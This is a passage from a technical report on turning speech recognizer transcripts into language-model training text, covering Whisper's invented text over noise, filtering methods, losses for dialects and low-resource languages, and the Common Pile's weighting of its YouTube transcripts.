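In the best-known study, whose results Zolkepli summarizes, Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence, made false associations or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are common in aphasia. These figures are for Whisper and this kind of interview, and a podcast with fast speakers could have a much lower rate.

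In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on audio with no speech, so that any words in the transcripts had to be invented. They used 301,317 files of noises, natural sounds and silence, leaving out music because they couldn't reliably tell which pieces had vocals. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of the files. When the researchers cut or joined 200 of them to different lengths, the rate was 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths, so the text doesn't depend on the noise alone.

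Newer recognizers also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several on 1,000 deliberately difficult clips, some of which contained very faint speech under heavy noise. Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Fun-ASR each produced text for 25% to 29% of the clips that had no transcribable speech.

| Audio | Recognizer | Clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
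| Interviews, with and without aphasia | Whisper | About 1% | Koenecke and colleagues |
| 301,317 files without speech or music | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| 42 clips of quiet room noise | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| 600 clips of music, perhaps with some singing | Whisper large-v3 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| 1,000 difficult noise clips | Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR | 25.2% each | Xu and colleagues |
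| The same 1,000 clips | Fun-ASR | 29.3% | Xu and colleagues |

The rates are not a ranking of recognizers, because the audio and settings differ.

Recognizers also invent text while people are talking. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators listened to 3,611 clips of company earnings calls and marked any transcribed words that had no counterpart in the audio. Each of the seven recognizers tested had invented text, at rates ranging from 21% to 44% of the clips. Rates on ordinary calls should be far lower, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed most. Some of the invented text was in transcripts with a word error rate of only about 6%, so a low error rate doesn't rule it out.

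How a developer cuts the audio greatly affects how much unspoken text ends up in the transcripts. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two obvious signs of such text: a token repeated six or more times in a row, and words where a detector found no speech. One of these signs appeared in 0.41% of clips from podcasts and YouTube videos that someone had already cut to the speech, compared with 54.7% of clips from uncut YouTube audio. A developer who tests a recognizer on clips cut to the speech and then runs it on whole files could therefore badly underestimate the problem.

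### An estimate for 470,000 hours

Suppose that 5% of the 470,000 hours Kandpal and colleagues transcribed for the Common Pile contained no speech, and that Whisper processed it in half-minute windows:

470,000 hours × 5% = 23,500 hours = 2.82 million windows

2.82 million × 40.3% ≈ 1.14 million invented passages

The 5% is an assumption, and voice activity detection would reduce the total. The estimate also treats the silence as whole windows, although much of it would be short pauses between sentences. On the other hand, the 40.3% comes mostly from shorter clips without music. The 62% that Barański and colleagues measured for thirty-second clips would give 1.76 million passages, but the 200 files behind that figure were unusually prone to the problem even at their original lengths.

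If invented passages average four words, 1.14 million of them contain about 4.6 million words, or 0.1% of the roughly 4.5 billion that the speech would yield at 10,000 words an hour. A few phrases account for much of this invented text. "Thanks for watching" and "thank you for watching" made up 12.9% of the invented passages that Barański and colleagues collected. At that rate, the transcripts would contain about 147,000 false sign-offs. Many of the videos do end that way, so the false copies would mostly exaggerate a pattern already in the data.

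Litterer and colleagues, who built the podcast corpus, reviewed more than 100 transcript segments for hallucinated text and found it in only one. That text came at the end of a transcript and had timestamps after the audio ended, so software could easily remove it. They concluded that hallucinated text was mostly not a problem in their data.

This is plausible for podcasts, which are mostly talk, but the check was small. One case in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and even 1% of segments would be a lot of text across 650,000 hours. They also treated repeated phrases, which their filter removed, as a separate problem.

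### Detecting speech first

The first step is to remove silence and noise before transcription. Barański and colleagues tested this on clips of speech with unrelated sounds added before or after them. Without any processing, the word error rate was 104.8%, because Whisper produced so much extra text. Cutting everything the Silero detector classed as non-speech lowered the rate to 8.0%, while using an older detector, WebRTC, lowered it only to 68.3%.

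Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a similar benefit with WhisperX, a version of Whisper that runs a speech detector first. The share of clips with invented text fell from 47% to 5%, averaged over three collections of non-speech sounds. WhisperX also made fewer mistakes than Whisper on recordings of people reading books aloud, and rejected none of those clips.

Some noise is harder to recognize. Wang and colleagues report that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in one of the same sound collections, so it would pass nearly 40% of the noise to the recognizer. At that rate, about 440,000 of the invented passages estimated above would remain, compared with about 126,000 at the reduction measured with WhisperX.

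Audiobook readers speak clearly into a microphone, so the lack of rejected clips is weak evidence that quiet speech would be kept. Silero, for example, cut many of the words from Mansoor and colleagues' whispered recordings. Developers should therefore keep the discarded audio until someone has listened to a sample of it.

### Phrase lists and repetition tests

Next, software can search the transcripts for phrases that the speech recognition model is known to invent. Barański and colleagues listed the phrases that Whisper had written more than four times over non-speech audio, then dropped any that are common in English. Removing the listed phrases and collapsing loops of repeated text cut the word error rate in their test from 104.8% to 17.1%. With Silero alone the rate was 8.0%, and adding both steps after it lowered the rate to 6.5%.

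To avoid deleting real speech, the list has to leave out some invented phrases. "Thank you" was the most frequent invention, at almost 25% of the total, but the researchers left it off because people say it all the time. A list also works poorly on unfamiliar inventions. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from one sound collection, but on another it reduced the share of clips with invented text only from 76.1% to 75.4%.

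Zolkepli merged several public lists into one with 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real clips without speech, 54% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips with speech from the same source, roughly a fifth of outputs also matched, and some of those phrases were probably actually spoken. Deleting every match would also remove every genuine "thanks for watching", so a developer should delete a listed phrase only where the speech detector found nothing or where the timestamps run past the end of the file.

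Loops need a separate test. They are rare but can add a great many words. When Zolkepli dropped the roughly 1% of clips in which one recognizer had repeated a token six or more times, that recognizer's word error rate on real Malaysian speech fell from 60.7% to 33.9%.

The test has to suit the length of the repeated text. The podcast corpus rule limits any one four-word phrase to 5% of the total, which catches a short phrase that repeats hundreds of times. But the main line in the Ethiopian transcript has 19 words, so a loop of it contains 19 different four-word phrases, each making up about 5.3% of the loop. The loop would have to fill about 95% of the transcript before the rule removed it. Checking for identical consecutive lines would work better, and the pipeline could then delete the extra copies instead of the whole episode.

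Repetition tests also delete words that people really did repeat, such as song choruses, chants and responses in prayers. Religion is the largest podcast category, so a developer should check what such a test removes from religious services before running it on the whole dataset.

### Checking with a second recognizer

Two recognizers should mostly agree on clear speech, but the text they invent will often differ, especially when it loops. Zolkepli reports that turbo, the faster version of Whisper large-v3, looped on only 17.2% of the clips where large-v3 had looped.

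Barański and colleagues used disagreement between recognizers to find clips for HALAS. They ran all seven recognizers on 119 hours of calls, calculated the word error rate between every pair of transcripts, and chose clips from among those with the highest rates. Whisper large-v3 had invented text in 23.8% of the chosen clips. This suggests that disagreement is a useful warning sign, but they report no matching figure for clips on which the recognizers agreed, so the study doesn't show how much invented text such a check would remove.

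All the chosen clips contained speech, and large-v3's transcripts of about three quarters of them had no invented text. A developer who deleted every clip with strong disagreement would therefore probably lose mostly difficult speech, much of it transcribed with ordinary errors. It makes more sense to transcribe those clips again with a better recognizer, or to have someone listen to a few.

Agreement between recognizers is also weak evidence that someone said a stock phrase. Thirteen inventions, including "thank you", "okay" and "you know", appeared in the lists of all seven recognizers. The different versions of Whisper had especially similar lists, so one version is a poor check on another. Even a recognizer from another company may not be independent of Whisper. NVIDIA trained Parakeet v3 partly on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that filtering the obvious inventions out of such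 transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because the new recognizer is then never trained on noise paired with an empty transcript.

### Changing the recognizer itself

The last option is to change Whisper so that it produces less text over noise. Wang and colleagues switched off the decoder's 20 attention heads, which control how strongly each earlier token affects the next, one at a time. Three of the heads were responsible for over three quarters of the cases of invented text on city sounds. They then retrained only those three heads on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder the same way almost eliminated text over noise, but it also raised the word error rate on speech to 100%.

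Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left the trained weights alone and edited the decoder's internal state while it ran. They compared non-speech clips that produced text with ones that didn't, and found the main directions in which the internal states differed. If *h* is the state and the rows of *B* are those directions, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* − α(*hB*ᵀ)*B*

where α sets how much of the difference to remove. In the "gated" version, they made the edit only when Whisper's own estimate gave at least a 5% chance that the clip had no speech. Aparin and colleagues made a similar kind of change in the encoder.

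| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips with invented text | Cost on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain three attention heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% to 15.5% | WER on clear audiobooks up from 2.12% to 2.19% |
| Edit the decoder's state, gated (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2% to 4.1% | Rejects 2.9% of clear and 1.4% of harder audiobook clips |
| The same edit on every clip | 47.2% to 0.9% | Rejects 10.5% and 11.5% |
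| Edit the encoder's state (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% to 27.3% | A small rise in WER |
| Retrain on noise and on spoken stock phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9% to 47.8% | WER on clear audiobooks up from 3.5% to 4.1%, with larger losses across 58 languages |

The starting rates differ because the teams used different clips and settings, so the sizes of the reductions are only roughly comparable.

Zolkepli's experiment shows that a low rate of invented text can be misleading, because the model may also be leaving out real speech. One existing Malay version of Whisper, whose training had included non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of noise clips, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it also recovered only 41% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 70% for large-v3, and it left out all the speech in 58% of clips where a word or sound was repeated. Zolkepli therefore had speech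 synthesizers read out thousands of phrases that Whisper often invents, and trained on those clips alongside the noise. The best resulting model recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, and the rate at which it wrote words for quiet room noise fell from 61.9% to 2.4%.

A good speech detector is the better choice for most developers, because WhisperX reduced invented text nearly as much as the gated edit did and rejected none of the audiobook clips. Changing the recognizer is more useful when the detector removes too much quiet speech.

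### Why rare inventions get through

In Barański and colleagues' 2025 study, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of large-v3's outputs over non-speech audio. A developer can add such phrases to a list after seeing them a few times. But nearly 40,000 outputs, 33% of the total, appeared only once. At that rate, about 375,000 of the 1.14 million passages in the estimate would be one-offs, although some of them would recur in a larger collection.

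Invented text that is plausible and appears only once leaves little evidence in the transcript. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding the inventions that annotators had marked in large-v3's transcripts of earnings calls. They scored each method by how often it ranked a transcript with invented text above one without, so guessing would score 50%. Searching for known phrases scored 53.8%, and looking for repetition scored 50.3%. Measuring how unlikely the wording was scored 66%, but fluent inventions often have likely wording.

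A large language model didn't solve this either. The best version, built on Gemini 3 Flash, scored 58.7% when given a correct transcript for comparison, on a measure that penalizes both missed invented text and false alarms. It scored 32.8% without the correct transcript, which a developer won't have.

A small network trained on the decoder's internal states worked better. It found 67% of the transcripts with inventions, and 58% of the transcripts it flagged had one. It is useful for choosing which clips to check again, but deleting everything it flagged would lose a lot of good text. When this network was compared with a text-based test and a language model, 12% of the inventions were missed by all three. Almost all of these were single words such as "was" or "the", which would do little harm in training data.

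Invented sentences that appear only once are the hardest to remove, but they may also be the least likely to affect a language model. Each is a single sentence among billions of words, while a false sign-off can appear more than a hundred thousand times in much the same form. The main exception is an invented claim about a real person or a small place that the rest of the training data hardly mentions.

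## Languages and dialects that drop out

Filters that remove invented text also remove some real speech, and some groups of speakers lose much more of it than others. Often, these groups already had fewer published recordings in their languages or dialects, and recognizers transcribed those recordings less accurately. These losses multiply, so a group can lose a modest amount at each stage and still end up with very little of the training text.

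### What people record and publish

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, including 95 speech datasets with 775,000 hours of audio. The number of languages had risen to more than 600, but the distribution of speech data across languages had not become significantly more even since 2013. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same amount of data and close to 1 if one language has nearly all of it. The one improvement was in how evenly text was spread across language families, and that text was for post-training, so the figures don't describe pretraining text directly.

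Speech data can cover more languages without being spread more evenly among them. Adding one hour in each of 100 new languages raises the count by 100 but barely increases those languages' share of the total hours. For African speech datasets, for example, *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists 689 hours of Swahili, 192 of Somali, 14 of Luo and about 7 minutes of Konyanka Maninka.

A language can still benefit from a larger dataset when its share stays the same. If the amounts of English and Luo both grow tenfold, the Gini coefficient doesn't change, but there is ten times as much Luo to train a recognizer on.

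### From 99 languages to 1,600

Whisper's early results show how much training hours matter. The table combines training hours from *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) with the error rates that Radford and colleagues reported for the second version of the large model on sentences read aloud. The English figure is the total of 680,000 hours minus those for other languages and translations.

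| Language | Hours in Whisper's original training data | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 438,000 | 4.2% |
| Mandarin | 23,446 | 14.7% (characters) |
| Spanish | 11,000 | 3.0% |
| Russian | 9,761 | 5.6% |
| Korean | 7,793 | 14.3% |
| Japanese | 7,064 | 5.3% (characters) |
| Turkish | 4,333 | 8.4% |
| Hebrew | 688 | 27.1% |

Across all the languages they tested, Radford and colleagues found that the error rate halved with every 16-fold increase in training hours *h*. In other words,

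WER ∝ *h*^(−1/4)

By this rule, Hebrew would need about 11,000 hours, as many as Spanish had, to halve its error rate. But the rule is an average, and Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean all did worse than it predicts, perhaps because they have distinctive scripts and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominated the training data. The output was useless for some languages, with error rates of 95% for Yoruba, 102% for Punjabi and 104% for Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers.

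Recognizers have since become much better at this. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system of the same name that covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recognizer had covered before. On read sentences in 81 languages, its largest model had an average character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, of 5.6%, against 22.6% for Whisper large-v3. Much of that gap comes from a group of languages that Whisper handles very badly, but Omnilingual ASR was more accurate in 65 of the 81.

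Its accuracy still depends on how much transcribed speech was available for training:

| Transcribed speech for training | Languages | Character error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

These figures probably overstate how well it would transcribe a podcast. More than 1,000 of the languages are in a dataset of mostly religious recordings, so that dataset largely determines the averages. One version of the system had a character error rate of 2.9% on that dataset but 20.3% on new recordings the team commissioned, although the two sets also covered different languages. *WaxalNet* (2026), a test of recognizers on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, notes that few of the large multilingual systems have been evaluated on such speech.

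A recognizer with a character error rate near 10% can still get many words wrong. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) compares recognizers on Bambara, a major language of Mali. The best one, from a specialist developer, had a character error rate of 13.6% and a word error rate of 47.5%. All five versions of Whisper tested had word error rates above 100%, and large-v3 did worse than the tiny version.

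No single recognizer is best for every language. *BuzzASR* (2026) built separate recognizers for 102 languages. With the better of two versions chosen for each language, they made fewer word errors than Whisper large-v3 in 78 languages and fewer than the largest Omnilingual model in 53, but they beat every rival in only 39. Some recognizers that do well in English cover far fewer languages. NVIDIA's Parakeet v3, for example, handles 25, so a developer who chooses it from an English leaderboard leaves out most of the world's languages.

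### Dialects within a language

A recognizer can support a language and still transcribe many of its speakers badly. The best-known evidence comes from a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, which tested recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on more than 2,000 matched utterances by Black and white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the errors came more from pronunciation than from vocabulary or grammar.

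Scott and colleagues found a smaller gap in their own test of four commercial recognizers. Sixteen people from the Pacific Northwest read the same words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today". The average error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. With four speakers in each group, one unusual voice could change an average considerably. Results also differed between recognizers. Amazon's error rate was 9% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, while IBM's was 21% for both. The tests took place in 2022, so these figures don't describe the companies' current products.

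Metzger and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets and found that the performance gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking, according to Mojarad and Tang's *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026). *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four American dialects in which recognizers did worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

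Comparing error rates from different datasets can mislead developers, because the recordings may differ in more than dialect. Whisper does far worse on interviews with African American speakers than on TED talks, but the interviews are also unscripted, and some of the tapes in the collection date from the 1960s. Matched recordings, like those in the 2020 study, give a better estimate of the effect of dialect.

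Mojarad and Tang studied how two features of African American English contribute to speech recognition errors, using five recognizers and 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. One feature is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Leaving out the verb had the larger effect on the word error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping the consonant mostly affected the word itself, so recognizers could often get that word wrong while the overall rate barely changed. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, but neither measurably worsened the other.

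Larger or better-trained versions of the same recognizers made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. A developer who uses a larger model will therefore probably get a cleaner corpus in which the same features still cause errors.

### When the transcript translates the speaker

A recognizer can also capture the meaning of dialect speech but write it in another variety. About 5.5 million people speak Swiss German, a group of dialects with no standard spelling. They generally write in Standard German, and Swiss television uses it for subtitles. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) found that Whisper also writes Swiss German speech as Standard German, although OpenAI doesn't list Swiss German among the languages Whisper supports. Whisper may have learned this from subtitles. *Fine-tuning Whisper on Low-Resource Languages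 for Real-World Applications* (2024) suspected that OpenAI had trained Whisper on Swiss public television, so it tested the model only on later broadcasts.

Dolev and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on Swiss German speech from three existing collections and half an hour of mock clinical interviews. In the interviews, it often removed small words such as *halt* and *einfach*, which convey attitude and are hard to translate. It also switched between two past tenses, although Swiss German has only one. Some changes affected the meaning. For example, a sentence meaning "and so it's a bit of both" became "so it's both".

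Word error rate is a poor guide to how well a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. On the interviews it was 33% when Whisper received continuous recordings and 37% on short clips. Those rates are high, but 28 German or Swiss German speakers compared Whisper's output for 119 sentences with the correct translation and gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. The word error rate overstated the errors because a sentence can have several good translations. In one parliamentary clip, Whisper correctly included the word for "and", which the official minutes had left out, so its error rate for that three-word sentence was 33%.

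The error rate also did not measure the loss of the dialect, because the reference transcripts were in Standard German. A transcript with a perfect score of 0% would have contained no Swiss German.

Accuracy varied by dialect even by this measure, from 16.9% for Grisons to 29.7% for Walser. Each dialect in that collection had only one speaker, so the differences may partly reflect individual voices.

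For many purposes, it is useful that Whisper turns Swiss German speech into Standard German text. A Swiss person taking minutes would also write Standard German, and Dolev and colleagues recommend Whisper to anyone who wants such transcripts. A language model trained on them could learn what Swiss German speakers know and think, but almost nothing about how they talk, even if the developer had recorded thousands of hours of their speech.

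Machine transcription could also erase features of African American English. If someone says "They walking too fast" and the recognizer writes "They are walking too fast", that counts as one error in four words when scored against a word-for-word reference. If the person who made the reference also added "are", the change isn't counted as an error. Other changes alter the meaning. In this dialect, "be" can mark something that happens regularly, and Mojarad and Tang cite earlier research in which "be comin'" could be transcribed as "became".

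Suppose an hour of speech contains 10,000 words, including 100 dialect forms. If the recognizer changes all 100 and nothing else, the word error rate is 1%, which most developers would consider excellent. Counting the dialect forms separately would show that none survived.

Whole languages can disappear in a similar way, because Whisper can translate speech into English as well as transcribe it. Radford and colleagues kept non-English speech with English transcripts as examples of translation, and had more hours of it than of non-English speech transcribed in its own language. A developer who chooses the wrong setting could therefore turn a Korean podcast into fluent English text, which would probably pass an English quality check.

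### Mixed speech and wrong labels

Many pipelines assign one language to each recording, but many people mix languages within a sentence. Zolkepli describes Malaysian speech that routinely switches between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. He writes that people choose Whisper for such speech because it handles language changes within a clip fairly well. Even so, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 31.8% on real Malaysian speech.

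*MUSCAT* (2026) tests recognizers on scientific discussions in which the language changes between speakers. Whisper was the most accurate of four models in every language, though it did worst on Vietnamese. The comparison used hand-marked segments, so it probably understates the errors on raw recordings. A newer approach is to tell the recognizer which languages to expect. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system for 30 languages that accepts a list such as Chinese, English and Japanese.

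If the recognizer misidentifies the language, the whole transcript can be wrong. *Probing Whisper's Sub-token Decoder Across Diverse Language Resource Levels* (2025) reports that Whisper often misidentified speech in languages such as Uzbek, Swahili and Danish, or used nonstandard spelling. The researchers therefore left these languages out of their analysis. Simpler versions of Omnilingual ASR sometimes produced text in the wrong script, which makes nearly every character an error. Keren and colleagues largely fixed this by giving the model a code for the language and script.

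Labels for regional varieties can be wrong too. Tanaka, Clifton and colleagues (2022), in *Cem Mil Podcasts*, transcribed 123,054 Portuguese podcast episodes for Spotify with a recognizer that required them to choose between Brazilian and European Portuguese. They chose by the label on the show or episode, or by country of origin if there was no label. If that was missing too, they chose Brazilian because Brazil has more podcasters. They transcribed 93% of the episodes as Brazilian, and a manual check found Brazilian words in some of the transcripts labeled European. Defaulting to Brazilian is a sensible way to reduce total errors, but the errors from missing labels then fall on European Portuguese, the smaller group.

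### What the filters discard

Koluguri and colleagues' pipeline for 25 European languages kept 60.7% of the original hours overall, but only about 20% of the Bulgarian and Ukrainian audio in one large YouTube collection. It dropped recordings with several languages and clips in which Whisper detected a language other than the expected one. In a collection of European Parliament speeches, it also dropped clips where Whisper was less than 80% confident about the language. The finished dataset had 275,000 hours of English and 933 of Ukrainian.

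Some of that loss was justified. The YouTube labels were unreliable, so many clips labeled Bulgarian may have been in another language. The stricter filtering also seems to have improved the data. A Croatian recognizer trained on 2,100 hours from this pipeline had an error rate of 17.1% on read sentences, compared with 17.9% for one trained on 2,700 hours from an earlier pipeline. But when the label and Whisper's guess disagree, either could be wrong, and Whisper's guesses are probably worse for the languages it had the least training data for.

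Text filters can then remove more dialect text. Mojarad and Tang cite Deas and colleagues (2025), who found that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in open pretraining collections, and that common quality filters removed it more often than they removed mainstream American English.

An example with invented figures shows how such losses add up. Groups A and B each start with 10,000 hours of speech, and three filters treat them differently:

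| Step | Kept from A | Kept from B | Hours left, A | Hours left, B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Speech detection | 95% | 80% | 9,500 | 8,000 | 46% |
| Language check | 99% | 95% | 9,405 | 7,600 | 45% |
| Quality filter | 90% | 70% | 8,465 | 5,320 | 39% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of B to A by the ratio of the rates at which it keeps them:

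(0.80 / 0.95) × (0.95 / 0.99) × (0.70 / 0.90) ≈ 0.63

B therefore ends up with 0.63 hours for every hour of A, or 39% of the total. The quality filter reduces B's share the most, and the language check reduces it the least. If B had started with 10% of the recordings instead of half, it would have ended up with 6.5% of the total.

B's surviving transcripts may also be less accurate. If the recognizer gets 10% of A's words wrong and 20% of B's, B supplies only 36% of the correctly transcribed words. Repeating B's text about 1.6 times would restore its share of the hours but would also repeat the errors, and the people whose recordings were discarded would still be missing.

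### Languages with more speech than writing

For some languages, transcribing speech may still be the best way to get text. Keren and colleagues point out that many of the world's languages are mainly spoken and have few written resources or standard spellings, while folktales and political speeches survive as recordings. Transcription could produce useful amounts of text. A radio station that broadcasts ten hours of talk a day produces 3,650 hours a year, or about 36 million words at the rate measured for French.

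The main obstacle is accuracy. The best Bambara recognizer has a word error rate of 47.5%. If the errors were spread at random, only about 8% of four-word phrases would be entirely correct, compared with 66% at an error rate of 10%. A language model might still learn something from the Bambara transcripts, especially if the mistakes varied, but it would have little other text to learn the right spellings from.

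Several projects are trying to overcome this by collecting speech from the people who use these languages. VAANI is recording natural speech in more than 100 languages of the Indian subcontinent, and African Next Voices is building large datasets for African languages. For Omnilingual ASR, local organizations recruited and paid speakers of more than 300 languages, with an average of 10 hours of transcribed speech in each. The transcripts would contain only about 100,000 words per language, far too few to train a language model, but they are useful for training a recognizer that can transcribe the radio archives.

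These collections were designed mainly for speech recognition, so they don't show whether a language model learns a language better with transcripts than without them. The argument is still reasonable, because a developer who rejects all imperfect speech in such a language may have almost nothing to replace it with.

The available speech can also be narrow. The datasets that cover the most languages consist largely of religious recordings, including readings of the Bible. A model that learned a language mainly from these recordings would handle scripture much better than everyday conversation. Keren and colleagues also warn that outside institutions can take a community's language data and give little back, so they recommend working with local partners.

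### Checking each group of speakers

A developer should choose the groups before looking at the results. A show's description often gives its language, region and country of production. For dialects, it is better to ask speakers, or to have a sample labeled by people who know the dialect, than to guess someone's ethnicity from their voice.

| Stage | What to measure for each group |
|---|---|
| Collection | Hours, number of speakers and main subjects |
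| Speech detection | Share of hours kept, and how much real speech is in a sample of the rest |
| Language check | Share of clips with the correct language and script |
| Transcription | Word error rate, and share of dialect forms that survive |
| Text filters | Share of words kept, and how much good text is in a sample of the rest |
| Final mixture | Share of words, compared with the group's share of hours at the start |

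The reference transcripts for this check should record what people said, including dialect. Speakers of the dialect should write them, because others may correct the grammar without noticing. To measure how often the machine transcripts keep the dialect, they can list its distinctive forms in advance and check about 300 examples, which would give a percentage accurate to within about 6 points.

If a filter removes much more audio from one group than from another, the difference may be fair, because the first group's recordings might contain more music. Listening to 100 rejected clips from each group would usually show whether it is fair.

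### Reducing the losses

The easiest remedy is often to set a separate confidence threshold for each language. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 rejects 5% of good English clips but 30% of good Swahili ones. The developer can lower the Swahili threshold until it also rejects about 5% of good clips. This will let in more bad transcripts, so someone who speaks Swahili should check a sample of the newly accepted clips. If too many of their transcripts are bad, the developer needs a better recognizer, because changing the threshold cannot fix the transcripts.

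For mixed speech, the pipeline should detect the language of each segment and keep recordings that contain more than one language. If the developer already knows the languages or the script, they should give that information to the recognizer.

Local recognizers can make a large difference, as the Bambara results show. Dolev and colleagues report that on one Swiss German collection, a model trained on matching speech had an error rate of 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for Whisper. But additional training can also make a recognizer worse, as they report happened when *Spaiche* (2023) tried to adapt a medium-sized Whisper model to Swiss German.

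A local recognizer should be used only for the languages it was built for. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that matched large-v3 on English audiobooks, with an error rate of 3.5%. Across 58 languages, however, its typical character error rate was 105%, compared with 7.5% for large-v3, a failure that English tests alone would have missed.

A few transcribed examples can help when a language has no recognizer. Keren and colleagues built a version of their system that reads several transcribed clips before transcribing a new one. With ten examples, its average character error rate on 32 languages left out of its training was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. The transcripts are still too inaccurate for most training text, but they could give human transcribers a first draft.

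Human correction is expensive, so it should go where it helps most. For a language with less than ten hours of transcribed speech, the first priority is probably to reach ten hours, since Omnilingual ASR was far more accurate for languages with more than that. If correcting an hour of speech takes eight hours of work, one person could correct ten hours in about two weeks. The developer can then train a better recognizer on the corrected transcripts and run it on the rest of the archive. For dialects, correctors need clear instructions to fix transcription mistakes but leave the speaker's grammar alone.

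## Cleaning the transcripts and setting their share

Once developers have made the transcripts as accurate as their budget allows, they have to decide which to keep, what to cut from them and how many times to repeat them in training. The Common Pile is the best example, because Kandpal and colleagues published their settings for each of its 30 sources.

### What the Common Pile did with its YouTube text

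Whisper produced 1,129,692 transcripts from the hand-picked channels. Filters removed about 12% of them, leaving 998,104 transcripts, or 18.6 GB of text. One filter dropped transcripts that a classifier did not recognize as English, another dropped very short ones, and a pair of toxicity classifiers dropped abusive ones. A pattern search then replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Kandpal and colleagues do not report how many transcripts each filter removed.

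They used several other filters elsewhere in the collection but not on YouTube. They ran a quality classifier only on web pages. They filtered scanned books and patents, where errors tend to produce non-words such as "tbe", by scoring how common each document's words were. That filter would have done little for Whisper's output, whose mistakes are mostly real words. They also wrote patterns to strip boilerplate from some sources, but none for YouTube, so sponsor messages and sign-offs stayed in, along with any stock phrases that Whisper had invented.

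The next decision was how many passes to make over each source. A source's share of the mixture is its token count multiplied by its number of passes, divided by the mixture's total of about 1 trillion tokens.

| Source | Tokens in one pass | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube transcripts | 4.7 billion | 1 | 0.47% |
| UK parliamentary record | 2.4 billion | 6 | 1.4% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 14 billion | 6 | 8.6% |
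| US patents | 165 billion | 0.25 | 4.1% |

The low weight for YouTube is not evidence that machine transcripts make poor training data, because Kandpal and colleagues report no separate score for the YouTube text. They judged a source by training a small model on 28 billion tokens from that source alone. They did this only for sources with at least 7 billion tokens, enough to supply the text with fewer than four repeats. The YouTube text was too small to qualify.

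The team says it assumed that small sources were good and gave them six passes. The YouTube text was also small but got only one pass, and the team doesn't explain the exception. Six passes would have raised it to about 2.8% of the mixture. The parliamentary record is also speech and is even smaller, but human editors prepared it. Both sources are missing from the final phase of training, which used about 38 billion tokens from sources the team rated highly, so the omission isn't evidence about ASR specifically.

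### Advertisements

Podcasts and videos contain a lot of advertising. *Leveraging ChatGPT for Sponsored Ad Detection and Keyword Extraction in YouTube Videos* (2025) looked at educational channels and found sponsored segments in 45% of videos with automatic transcripts and 57% of those with manual ones. Hosts often read the ads in their own voice, and many shows use much the same script, so in training data the ads can resemble independent recommendations of the same product by hundreds of people.

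Software can find many of these passages. *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts* (2021) describes classifiers that use both the text and listening patterns. In one of its examples, a show called *Survival* contains a promotion for a podcast about dogs. *Modeling Language Usage and Listener Engagement in Podcasts* (2021) reports that a classifier of this kind labelled 95% of sentences correctly, but those sentences came from written episode descriptions, which are tidier than transcripts.

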